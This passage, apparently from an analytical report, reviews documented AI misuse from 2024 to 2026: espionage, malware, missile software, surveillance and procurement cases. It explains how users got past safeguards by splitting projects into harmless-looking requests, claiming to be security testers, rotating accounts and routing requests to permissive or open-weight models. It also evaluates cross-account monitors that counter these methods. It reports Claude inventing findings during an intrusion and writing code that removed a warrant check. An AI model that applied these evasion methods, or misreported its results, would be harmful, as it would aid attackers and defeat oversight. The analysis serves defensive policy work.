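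These users may have been open because they didn't think they were doing anything wrong. Monitoring dissidents is routine for a Chinese state security bureau, and official vocabulary makes it sound like administrative work. In its manual on using AI, the bureau told staff to have Claude play an intelligence analyst serving the state. This role looks like the expert personas in Google's reports, except that it matched the users' real work.

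State employees also risk little by being open. If Anthropic finds them, they lose an account, and their own government is unlikely to punish them for work it ordered. A secret weapons laboratory has far more to lose from exposure, so the inference is more plausible in biology, where Anthropic drew it, than in surveillance or propaganda. Users who reveal who they are and what they want are also easier to catch, so they are probably more common in the reports than among skilled users as a whole.

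Concealing a purpose takes little skill. MuddyWater claimed to be a student, which a beginner could have done just as easily. Refusals seem to stop users who are open about their purpose or give up quickly, and neither trait is a good measure of how much damage a user could do.

A request for one component of a program may reveal almost nothing about its purpose, so it can be harder to recognise as malicious than a request for a dossier on a dissident. Claude refused when two Iranian security units (GTG-34007) explicitly asked for profiles of people or for propaganda, but Anthropic says its safeguards let through many of their requests for surveillance software. One resulting tool was a browser extension that was disguised as a prayer-times utility and collected people's identities from social networks. Another Iranian developer had nine out of ten openly malicious requests refused, but had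 more success asking for smaller pieces of work.

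## Splitting a harmful project into harmless-looking requests

Task splitting means dividing a harmful project into requests that each look harmless. This is possible because most of the work in a harmful project is ordinary. Someone building spyware needs web pages, data storage and a lot of debugging, as do millions of honest programmers. A user who asks only for these parts may never be refused.

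A model or classifier that examines one request can estimate only how dangerous that request is. It should usually rate a routine piece of code as low-risk, even if the code will end up in spyware, so it can judge every request correctly and still miss the harmful project. Training a model to resist jailbreaks doesn't help much, because the user hasn't persuaded the model to break a rule.

The same problem arises when the requests are identical. After Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues gave an example in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (February 2025). A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. One click looks the same in both cases, and only the pattern over many clicks reveals the fraud. Sumers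 and colleagues point out that such patterns are hard to find with conventional classifiers, which reduce each interaction to a score.

The obvious remedy is to review more requests at once, but the developer then has to decide which ones belong to the same project. A user can evade a review of whole conversations by starting a new one for each part of the project, and a review of whole accounts by rotating accounts.

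### An espionage campaign against about 30 organisations

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious activity in Claude Code, a version of Claude that writes and runs programs. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), Anthropic reported that a group it labels GTG-1002 had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations in several countries. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. In a shorter summary under the same title, Anthropic said it had high confidence that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored.

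Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions. It doesn't name the victims or give an exact number, but it says they included major technology companies and government agencies. Most attempts apparently failed, or at least Anthropic could not confirm that they had succeeded.

The attackers gave Claude technical tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation, and they falsely claimed to work for security firms doing defensive tests. Anthropic calls this role-play the key to getting Claude to take part, so the case doesn't show how well splitting the project into tasks would have worked on its own.

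Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each intrusion, for example to approve the move from scouting to attack or to decide which data to take. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours to find a weakness and get in, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" and corrected the error a day later.

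Outside researchers criticised the report for offering too little that they could check. They can't check the 80 to 90% figure, for example, because Anthropic based it on the pace and volume of activity in its own records. The figure also covers only who did the work, so it doesn't show how many of the intrusions the group could have managed without Claude.

Claude's mistakes slowed the attackers down. According to Anthropic, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting publicly available information as a critical discovery. The attackers had to check everything Claude claimed to have found, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Unlike refusals, these errors were not a deliberate safeguard, and developers who make their models more accurate for honest customers will also make them more reliable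 for attackers.

Each task looked legitimate, but the campaign as a whole did not, and Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Automation therefore made the campaign easier to notice. Over the next ten days, investigators mapped the operation and banned accounts as they found them. The company also notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

This came too late for some of the victims, because the group had already taken their data. Anthropic also found signs that the group had handed lasting access to other teams, who could carry on without Claude. Anthropic doesn't say how long the campaign had run before anyone noticed it. Afterwards, the company improved its classifiers for hacking and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

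### Malware from Iran and missile software from Yemen

GTG-1002 was a well-funded and professional group, while GTG-30006 was the Iranian malware developer who used free accounts. Claude refused nine out of ten of this developer's openly malicious requests, but Anthropic says its safeguards were less consistent when the developer split the work into requests that each looked like normal web development and spread them over later, smaller sessions.

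Anthropic doesn't publish a refusal rate for the divided work or the number of requests behind "nine out of ten", so nobody outside the company can calculate how much the developer gained by splitting. The results suggest it was a lot. With Claude's help, the developer built a Windows surveillance program that recorded keystrokes and took screenshots, and tools for stealing the contents of email accounts. The project also included fake login pages and websites made to deliver malware. Some of these sites posed as a Farsi news brand or offered tools for getting around censorship, and they were meant to attack only visitors inside Iran.

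Anthropic doesn't say whom the developer worked for, though a government would have an obvious reason to target people looking for a way past state censorship. The developer used Claude to write and test the tools, not to run live operations, so Anthropic had little chance of seeing victims and reports none. It banned the accounts and shared what it had learned with public and private partners.

OpenAI describes the same behaviour in a Russian-speaking operator, apparently linked to criminal groups, who used several ChatGPT accounts to work on tools for stealing passwords and for keeping control of computers after a break-in. The model refused direct requests for malicious content, so the operator typically asked for components of the tools instead. Two companies with separately trained models have reported that refusals block openly malicious requests more reliably than requests for the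 components, which suggests that the weakness isn't specific to one company's training.

Software for a weapon can be just as hard to tell apart from harmless work, since civilian drones and aircraft also need programs that estimate position and keep a vehicle stable. Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen, GTG-87001, that used Claude Code in place of human software engineers to write guidance software. The group had three programmes:

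- a guided rocket that used a flight computer of the kind found in phones

- a ballistic missile with several stages and a range goal of more than 2,000 kilometres

- a family of missiles, one version of which was a hypersonic glide vehicle

The safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, though Anthropic gives no figures. The group hid what the software was for and spread the work over many sessions so that no single session revealed the whole aim. It got far enough to test-fire a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, because within hours the group asked Claude what had gone wrong.

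Anthropic doesn't claim that the safeguards caused that failure, and early rocket tests often fail for reasons unrelated to software. The company has no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon. The more ambitious missiles were stated goals, and Anthropic says it had only a limited view of the overall programme.

Anthropic banned the accounts, but by then the group had built a set of simulation tools that run offline without Claude. A user who splits up a project over a long period keeps each finished part, so a later ban can prevent only the rest. Anthropic has since introduced classifiers aimed specifically at weapons development and powerful explosives.

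### Work that looks routine at every step

Some users don't have to disguise anything, because their work already consists of small, routine tasks. GTG-27006 centred on a user who claimed to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau. This user had Claude look up suppliers, draft requests for quotes and write tender documents, as any purchasing department might. The items to be bought included German-made magnetic sensors, several thousand space-grade solar wafers, and oxygen systems for aircrew.

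Anthropic concluded that the user was buying goods with both civilian and military uses, probably for Russian government and defence customers, and was routing European products through other countries to get around trade controls. For some orders the user cited contracts with such customers, but for others Anthropic could not confirm the final buyer. Anthropic says such cases are particularly hard to catch because each request seems "individually mundane".

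That description fits the supplier searches and quotes better than the rest of the user's activity. The user also had Claude write briefings for a director that openly described the scheme as a way to evade European controls. A check on single requests could in principle have flagged those briefings, and Anthropic doesn't explain why its safeguards didn't stop them. The company banned the account and now watches for attempts to open new ones. It doesn't say how many of the goods arrived, although one message was about an order that had supposedly shipped.

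In the dating-app network, GTG-15001, the missing information was that the apps promised human matches and charged people to keep talking. Neither fact appeared in any of the conversations.

The studio ran more than 4,700 AI personas in two weeks of April 2026, according to Anthropic, and mixed them with real people at a ratio of about three to one. The real people were gig workers who took video calls and followed customers on social media, so that anyone with doubts would meet a human. A second company's model suggested replies for these workers, and a third model made profile pictures, so each AI developer could see only one part of the business. Anthropic had to tell the others what their models were doing, and it sent details of the apps to Apple and Google.

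Collecting more of Claude's conversations would have shown one customer running thousands of personas, but a legitimate companion service might do that too. To recognise the fraud, someone had to look at what the apps told their users.

### Why developers link sessions and accounts

An example with invented numbers shows how much a developer can gain by considering a user's requests together. Suppose one user in 1,000 is misusing a model, so the odds of misuse are 1 to 999 before anyone looks at a user's requests. Suppose also that malicious users are 1.5 times as likely as honest ones to make a certain kind of request. One such request is weak evidence of misuse, since plenty of honest users make them too.

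Under Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence, each such request multiplies the odds by 1.5. This holds if the requests are independent, meaning that a user of either type who has made one is no more likely to make another. After *n* requests, the odds are 1.5ⁿ to 999.

| Requests seen together | Odds of misuse | Probability of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 999 | about 0.15% |
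| 5 | 7.6 to 999 | about 0.8% |
| 10 | 58 to 999 | about 5% |
| 20 | 3,325 to 999 | about 77% |

Suppose a malicious user makes twenty of these requests from four accounts, five from each. An investigator who reviews the accounts separately would calculate a 0.8% probability that each belongs to a malicious user, far too low to justify a ban. If the investigator knew that one person held all four accounts, the same requests would raise the probability to 77%. Even then, nearly a quarter of users with such a record would be honest, so it would be sensible to investigate further before closing any accounts.

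Anthropic and OpenAI both say they work this way. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) says the company looks beyond single prompts and accounts to find more sophisticated attacks. One of its methods, which Sumers and colleagues developed, has a model summarise each interaction and then summarise the summaries, so that it can consider hundreds of interactions together. OpenAI (2025) says it concentrates on patterns of behaviour "rather than isolated model interactions". Anthropic published its account in August 2025, a month before it detected GTG-1002, so having these methods did not guarantee that it would catch a campaign before the first break-in.

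Real requests are not independent, so the estimate can be too high or too low. A professional security tester who makes one suspicious-looking request will probably make dozens as part of the job. The twentieth request then adds almost no evidence beyond the first, and 77% would be much too high. But two innocent-looking requests may make sense together only as steps in an attack, which makes the pair stronger evidence than multiplying their separate figures would suggest.

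*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compared the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned with a standard catalogue of hacking techniques. The group GTG-1002 had used 30 techniques, compared with a median of 16, and got the highest possible score on Anthropic's risk scale. Dozens of accounts that Anthropic considered medium-risk had used a similar range of techniques, but GTG-1002 differed in how it chained the steps together with little human involvement. Guru and colleagues say that Anthropic is now developing ways to detect such chaining, which a simple count of suspicious acts would miss.

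Resellers also make it harder to link requests correctly, because a shared account mixes many people's requests. If one person uses several resellers, the developer may never find out that requests from different accounts came from the same person.

One possible solution is to group requests by content, without trying to identify the senders. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that does this to detect hacking. An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score. The system then groups the request with similar ones from all users. Once a group contains enough mildly suspicious requests, a language model reads them together and decides whether they belong to one attack. About 99% of requests never reach this last step, so they pass with almost no extra delay.

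The researchers tested the monitor on simulated traffic in which attackers spread their work over separate accounts. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught 65.8% of the attacks while wrongly refusing something in 1.47% of the harmless conversations. The best ordinary monitor caught 55% at the same error rate. With stricter settings, the new monitor caught 85% and made mistakes in 4.3% of harmless conversations, while an ordinary monitor that caught as many made mistakes in about 9%. The new monitor also caught attacks roughly 30% earlier, which matters because attackers keep whatever the model has already produced.

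These gains are useful, but about a third of the attacks still got through at the lower error rate. The test conditions were also easier than real ones. A commercial service probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and Brown and colleagues found that the monitor's advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows. They state that the monitor does not solve the problem, and that a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

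Six people then spent two months attacking the monitor with full knowledge of how it worked. Their attempts exposed weaknesses that the researchers used to improve it, and unexpectedly showed that the monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks. People who try to jailbreak a model tend to reuse variations of the same text, even after they switch accounts, and the monitor could group these variations. If the developer compares requests across accounts, switching accounts therefore hides less than a user might expect.

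### How much skill splitting takes

To divide a project, a user has to know roughly what its parts are, put the results together and notice when something doesn't work. Hiding the purpose probably also makes the model less useful, because it can't point out that a component won't suit the whole if the user hasn't said what the component is for. A beginner who wants malware is more likely to ask for it directly, and Claude usually refused such requests from GTG-30006. This gives some support to the idea that safeguards stop unskilled users, although the developer in this case was not a beginner.

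The Yemeni group had a good deal of relevant knowledge. Anthropic says the people behind its weapons cases already had the hardware and experience with it, and used Claude for the software. GTG-1002 had enough expertise and staff to build a system that ran many intrusions at once. These cases alone would suggest that task splitting is mainly a method for governments and well-equipped armed groups.

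GTG-30006, which worked from free accounts, shows that splitting a harmful project into harmless-looking requests doesn't require state resources. Even if an Iranian agency was behind the work, nothing in Anthropic's description of how it was divided required an agency's money or staff. The developer needed a programmer's understanding of the product and the patience to keep asking, and many people outside government have both.

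The procurement manager and the dating-app studio knew their own businesses and needed even less knowledge of how AI safeguards work. They did not have to know anything about them, because their projects naturally divided into harmless-looking requests.

The expertise required may also be falling. Anthropic says in its 2026 report that GTG-1002's way of working has spread to every type of attacker it has investigated, from state services to individuals, and that free public software now reproduces much of the system such groups once had to build themselves. Users of that software still have to choose a target and judge the results, but they no longer have to plan each step of an attack.

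## Moving to weaker, rival and open models

A user who can't get one model to help with a project can take it to another. Criminologists call it displacement when crime moves elsewhere after someone guards the original target, and the idea applies to AI misuse too. How much a safeguard hinders a displaced user depends on how much more capable the refusing model is than the best model that will help. The hindrance lasts only until a model that will help catches up.

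Suppose one model could finish a job in a day but refuses, and another will do it in three days. The refusal delays the user by two days. If no model that accepts the job can do it, the project has to wait until one can. If every model can do it, as with translating a propaganda post, the user loses only the few minutes it takes to switch.

A user blocked from one model can switch to a weaker model from the same developer, use a rival's model, or run an open-weight model on private machines.

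### A weaker model from the same developer

A biology case is some of the best evidence that safeguards can hold back a capable user. In May 2026, Anthropic discovered that a researcher in a country where it doesn't offer Claude had been using the model for work on highly pathogenic bird flu. The research was dual use, since it could help scientists recognise a dangerous natural strain early but could also help someone create a dangerous strain. The researcher had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks.

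All the exchanges were with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are in the weakest class of models Anthropic offers. Anthropic's biology classifiers block this kind of work on its stronger models. Anthropic estimates that Claude gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design, and that a more capable model would have helped substantially more.

Anthropic has an interest in showing that its classifiers work, but independent test results also suggest that the researcher gave up a lot of ability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one score for general ability. Haiku 4.5 scored about 143, while Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had released the month before it found the researcher, scored about 156. That 13-point gap is larger than the 8-point gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight months apart. The score doesn't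 measure skill in biology specifically.

The researcher may have lost more capability than the classifiers made necessary. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Moonshot released in April 2026, scored about 152, although its margin of error slightly overlaps with Haiku's. Switching to Kimi would have reduced the loss from 13 points to about 5. The researcher may have preferred Claude, not known about the alternatives, or been using them as well, which Anthropic could not have seen. Displaced users don't always choose the best model available, so a safeguard can set them back more than it has to.

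Limiting users to weak models protects less as those models improve. Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models when it was released in October 2025, scored about the same as Claude Opus 4, the company's largest model five months earlier. Anthropic says its 2025 models were clearly too weak to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biology, but that it can no longer be sure of this for its current models. A developer that puts strict classifiers only on its strongest models will eventually have to extend them to its small ones.

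### A rival's model

Before releasing its GLM-5.3 model, Zhipu, the Chinese developer known abroad as Z.ai, set out to collect a leading US model's answers to hacking problems as training data. According to Anthropic, Zhipu first tried Claude Fable but gave up because Fable's cyber safeguards degraded the attempt. Zhipu's employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another US developer's top model because they judged the safeguards on those models to be weaker.

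The reports seldom include such direct evidence of why a user changed models, though Anthropic doesn't publish the messages behind it. Zhipu found one company's safeguards too much trouble even though it is a well-funded AI developer with expert staff.

The change of target doesn't seem to have hurt Zhipu's product much. Zhipu collected the hacking answers from the other developer's best model and used Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Zhipu was delaying the public release of GLM-5.3's files by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that by October GLM-5.3 led all open-weight models on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Fable's answers might have made it even better, but it is impossible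 to tell by how much.

Switching to another model took even less effort for the users of a platform that gave life-science researchers access to AI models in countries where Anthropic doesn't sell Claude. The platform served dozens of researchers, many of them virologists, at civilian and military institutions. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed research on the chikungunya virus at a military research institute. The research could lead to better vaccines but could also make the virus more dangerous.

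Anthropic found that its classifier had blocked every exchange related to those requests. But the platform's developer knew customers disliked being blocked, and had built a fallback that sent requests to a competitor's model if Claude would refuse them. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks that relayed the traffic. The operator returned within days and later set the platform to send biology requests to more permissive models from the start. Claude wrote much of the code for this change, which the developer had described as a fix for excessive refusals.

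The chikungunya research kept advancing, and Claude helped edit the write-ups. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists in its biology cases intended harm.

How much the classifier hindered these researchers depends on how good the competitor's model is at biology. Anthropic doesn't name that model, but it may be nearly as good as Claude, in which case the classifier made little difference. The bird-flu researcher was also a working scientist with institutional backing, so expertise probably doesn't explain why that person stayed on weak models while the platform's customers got help elsewhere. The customers had a supplier who switched models for them, and they may not have known which model was answering.

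The Chinese-linked hacking group UNC5673 had a pool of Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts, so if one company's model refused a request, the group could try another's with almost no effort. Propagandists can also switch models. The campaign against the Japanese prime minister apparently went ahead after OpenAI's model refused to help plan it.

When users can switch models this easily, the risk depends on the strongest model that will still comply, so a stricter classifier at one company achieves little until the others adopt something similar. Developers therefore have a practical reason to warn one another, as Anthropic did when it shared its findings about the biology platform with the other AI companies affected.

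### Open-weight models on private machines

Warnings between companies don't help once a user has downloaded an open-weight model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026, explains that classifiers, monitoring and bans all depend on controlling access to the model, and a developer gives up that control when it releases the files. The model may still be trained to refuse some requests, but anyone with the files can often undo that training easily. The developer also can't withdraw the model if it turns out to be dangerous.

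Some open models have weak safeguards even before anyone modifies them. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past these refusals with a few more attempts. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) describes a joint test by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting simulated attacks or trying to develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a security flaw.

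In Mali, a surveillance project (case GTG-50027) used a closed model for the engineering and local models for the daily work. Anthropic found that a single Claude subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, had used Claude for most of the engineering on a platform for the state intelligence service. The platform was designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards across all three national mobile operators. It collected call records, text messages and voice calls, recognised people by voice when they changed SIM cards, and flagged users of encryption and VPNs.

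The platform could also write an intelligence dossier on any phone number. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the consultant designed the platform to get around that rule and had Claude remove the warrant check from the part that wrote dossiers. Because the intelligence service ran the platform on its own premises with local models, Anthropic's ban ended the consultant's design work with Claude but didn't shut down the platform.

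Building such a system is much harder than using it. The consultant needed a strong model for the engineering, but a weaker one was apparently good enough to write dossiers. The gap in ability between closed and open models protects people only while a project needs the better model, so Anthropic would have had to catch the consultant before the platform was finished. The consequences could be serious, since Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented that Malian security services detained and abducted journalists and opposition figures.

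A Chinese defence researcher, GTG-17002, also ran a private model alongside Claude. The researcher used Claude to build about 16 software modules for jamming radar and suppressing air defences, and produced 12 versions of the suite. Partway through, the researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including air bases and a command bunker. The software connected to a self-hosted model on an internal network.

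Anthropic banned the accounts but doesn't say what the private model did or whether the software still works. The researcher had links to Chinese military research institutions and risked exposing sensitive work by sending it to an American company. The researcher had a private model, so probably took that risk because Claude was noticeably better at the programming. Losing Claude may therefore have been a real setback, at least until a comparable open model appeared.

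Other tasks don't need a leading model. Malware used by the Russian group APT28 called an open-weight model, and if that model was good enough for the job, a refusal from Gemini or Claude would have barely hindered the group. When attackers use an open model through a hosting company, that company can cut them off, but they can move to another host or run the model themselves.

Beginners who can't set up a private model may look for a criminal chatbot, which sellers advertise as having no restrictions. But the underground service in Google's February 2026 report ran on jailbroken commercial models, so its customers still depended on AI developers, who could close the accounts or train their models to resist the jailbreak. The seller's choice suggests that commercial models were worth the effort of jailbreaking at the time. As open models improve, sellers will have less reason to depend on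 a company that can shut them down.

### How far open models trail

Researchers estimate the lag between open and closed models by testing an open model, finding the closed model it matches, and counting the months between their release dates. The result depends on the tests they choose and on whether they measure general ability or a particular skill.

Epoch AI found that the best open models trailed in general ability by an average of four months between January and May 2026. CAISI estimated longer gaps. It put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In July, CAISI found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, but matched a more recent model in hacking.

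AISI tested hacking ability on 70 separate tasks and on simulated networks where the model has to plan and carry out a long attack by itself. GLM-5.2 came closer to the leading closed models on the separate tasks than on the networks. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because they come from only a few simulations.

In December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's newest open model had matched Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Mythos 5 dates from June 2026. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its files in November.

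| Source | Date of estimate | Ability | Open model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | Average of the best models | 4 |
| CAISI, via Digital Watch | Spring 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking, separate tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 |
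| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| AISI | December 2026 | Hacking, simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 to 5 |

A reasonable estimate for late 2026 is therefore a lag of four to seven months in hacking and four to eight in general ability. The hacking lag is shorter than the six to ten months AISI measured through most of 2025, but AISI's December results suggest it has stopped shrinking for now.

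Models a few months apart can still differ greatly in what they can do. In July, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on an attack against a simulated corporate network. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the best US models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven in ten for the strongest closed models.

However, the testers had switched off the safeguards on the US models to measure their full ability, while customers get those models with the safeguards on. An attacker blocked by those safeguards may already get more help from Kimi K3 than from the US models.

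An attacker can also make up for a weaker model by trying more often. If each attempt independently has a one-in-ten chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which passes 70% at twelve attempts. Open models tend to be cheap, which makes repetition more practical. AISI estimated that one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far than GLM-5.2.

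This calculation probably makes repetition look too easy. The one-in-ten rate comes from a single success, and the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. In a real company, the first few failed attempts might alert the security staff and make later ones less likely to work.

### What a few months' delay is worth

The lag is the longest a safeguard can delay someone who is ready to use an open model, and many users will wait less. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and GLM-5.2 reached a similar level of hacking ability in June. A user blocked by Opus 4.6's safeguards in February would have waited about four months for an equivalent open model, while someone who first tried in May would have waited about one. A rival's closed model that complied with the request could have ended the wait sooner.

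By the time an open model matches a closed one, developers usually have a better closed model on sale. An attacker forced onto open models therefore gets each new ability eventually, but a few months later than anyone who can use the best models freely. This lag matters most when attackers and defenders are competing to find the same flaws. AISI describes it as time for defenders with access to the strongest closed models to prepare.

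A security fix doesn't protect people until they install it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The developers had published these fixes but had not yet delivered them to users. An attacker with an open model can thus use a published fix to attack people who haven't installed it, if the delay is long enough.

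Defenders can use open models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. The article quotes Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, who argues that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. If that is right, a delay of four to seven months helps well-staffed software companies more than it helps many of the organisations that use their products.

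Even withholding a model from the public may delay access to comparable capabilities by only a similar amount of time. Anthropic has never released Mythos 5 to the general public, but within about five months anyone could download a model that matched it on AISI's three networks. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network, and Mythos 5 is no longer Anthropic's most capable model.

These figures don't apply to biology, as AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking tests. The value of a delay probably differs too. A delay of a few months can give a victim time to fix a flaw before a thief exploits it, whereas a laboratory programme that runs for years could do other work while it waits for a better open model.

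### How distillation may shorten the delay

A company that makes open models can start distilling a closed model as soon as that model goes on sale. Anthropic says Alibaba used answers from Claude to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7.

A model trained on Claude's answers gains some of Claude's abilities without its safeguards. Classifiers and account monitoring run separately from Claude, so this training doesn't copy them. A company could copy Claude's refusals by including them in the training data, but one that wants a more capable model has good reason to leave them out.

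Anthropic says its research found that distillation can help a model acquire dangerous abilities in biology and hacking even when the collected answers contain little about either subject. Its explanation is that general reasoning improves performance on nearly every task. If so, a developer can't prevent the transfer just by blocking dangerous questions. Anthropic gives no figures for the size of the effect, and it competes with the companies it accuses.

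There are also signs that specialised skills are harder to copy. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was weak at developing exploits. In the 41 tasks of the test by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 never reached the most serious level, at which an attacker can run any code on the target. The best US models reached it in 20 tasks on average. A model can't learn much about exploits from a teacher model whose safeguards keep it from writing them. Zhipu may have sought hacking answers in particular because of this problem.

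It is hard to estimate how much distillation shortens the lag. AISI's estimate of the lag fell between 2025 and July 2026, when several of the campaigns that Anthropic describes were under way, but the Chinese developers were also doing their own research. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5, so unless it missed one, Moonshot matched that model on AISI's networks without copying it directly. However, Moonshot had collected large numbers of answers from Claude's Opus models. Restricting access to the strongest model prevents direct copying, but a competitor can still combine its own research with what it learns from the models on sale.

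## What attackers gained from the models, 2024 to 2026

When someone gets past a safeguard, the harm depends on what the model then does for them. Translating a phishing email saves a criminal a few minutes, but a model that carries out a break-in may let them attack companies they couldn't attack before. Researchers call this gain "uplift", which is how much more a user achieves with the model than with the other means available. Between 2024 and 2026, the reported uplift in hacking grew from saving a little time to carrying out whole intrusions. Propagandists could produce text more cheaply, but in most cases few people read it.

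### Speed, scale and depth

Anthropic describes uplift in terms of speed, scale and depth, but doesn't define them exactly. Roughly, speed is how fast an attacker works, scale is how many targets they can handle, and depth is how far they get into a target or how hard a task they can manage. A spy agency with expert programmers may gain mostly speed, while a beginner who can now produce working malware gains depth.

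To measure uplift, an investigator has to know what the user would have done otherwise. Suppose a thief breaks into 12 companies in a month with one developer's model, and would have broken into nine with a rival's model and three with no AI. AI then accounts for nine of the break-ins (12 minus three), but the first model accounts for three (12 minus nine), which is the most its developer could have prevented by refusing to help. At best, the developer sees the 12 break-ins and has to guess the other two numbers.

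Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) includes rare evidence of what attackers do without a model. In October 2024, a North Korean group that infects software developers' computers through fake job interviews opened four Claude accounts. Automated checks banned two of them before they sent any requests, and the group abandoned the others. Outside researchers have since counted more than 140 victims of the campaign and found new malware. The group could do serious harm without those accounts, but it may have used another model, and nobody knows whether Claude would have raised the number of victims.

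More often, investigators use a user's questions to infer what the user could have done alone. Someone who needs help with every basic error in a program probably couldn't have written it unaided. But such questions show only that the user needed help, and another model might also have provided it.

### Faster routine work

In 2024 and early 2025, Microsoft, OpenAI and Google all reported that hackers were using AI to speed up routine work and had gained no new abilities from it. OpenAI's October 2025 report reached much the same conclusion, and the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop called this a long-running theme in its coverage of the report.

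One of the groups in that report wrote in Chinese and targeted Taiwan's semiconductor industry, American universities and think tanks, and critics of the Chinese Communist Party. It used ChatGPT to write phishing emails in Chinese, English and Japanese and to fix its hacking tools. OpenAI judged the group technically competent but unsophisticated, and noted that its email signatures contained implausible contact details. ChatGPT likely helped the group code faster, adjust more quickly when something failed, and make fewer of the language mistakes that can give a phishing email away.

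Scammers also used ChatGPT for administrative work. A scam centre, very probably in Myanmar, used it to draw up schedules, assign desks and dormitory places, and manage accounts. Some staff asked it about the criminal penalties for online fraud.

### People working beyond their skills

Anthropic described larger gains two months before OpenAI's report. One criminal, GTG-2002, used Claude Code to steal data and extort its owners. Anthropic says the operation potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions.

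The criminal threatened to publish the stolen data unless the victims paid. Claude analysed their financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. The demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000, and Anthropic reports no payments. The criminal gave Claude preferred methods and a cover story about authorised security testing, but left many decisions to Claude, such as how to get into a network and which data to take.

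Anthropic concluded that one person with AI can have the impact of a criminal team. The number of victims suggests that AI greatly increased the scale of the attacks, but the criminal already had working methods to give Claude and so was not a beginner.

GTG-5004, a seller of ransomware kits based in Britain, apparently knew much less. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand money to unlock them. The seller advertised the kits on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200 while claiming that they were for education and research. According to Anthropic, the seller did not seem able to write the encryption or the parts that avoid detection without Claude. The kits could extend this gain in technical ability to buyers who know even less. Anthropic doesn't report how many people bought a kit or whether anyone used one in an attack.

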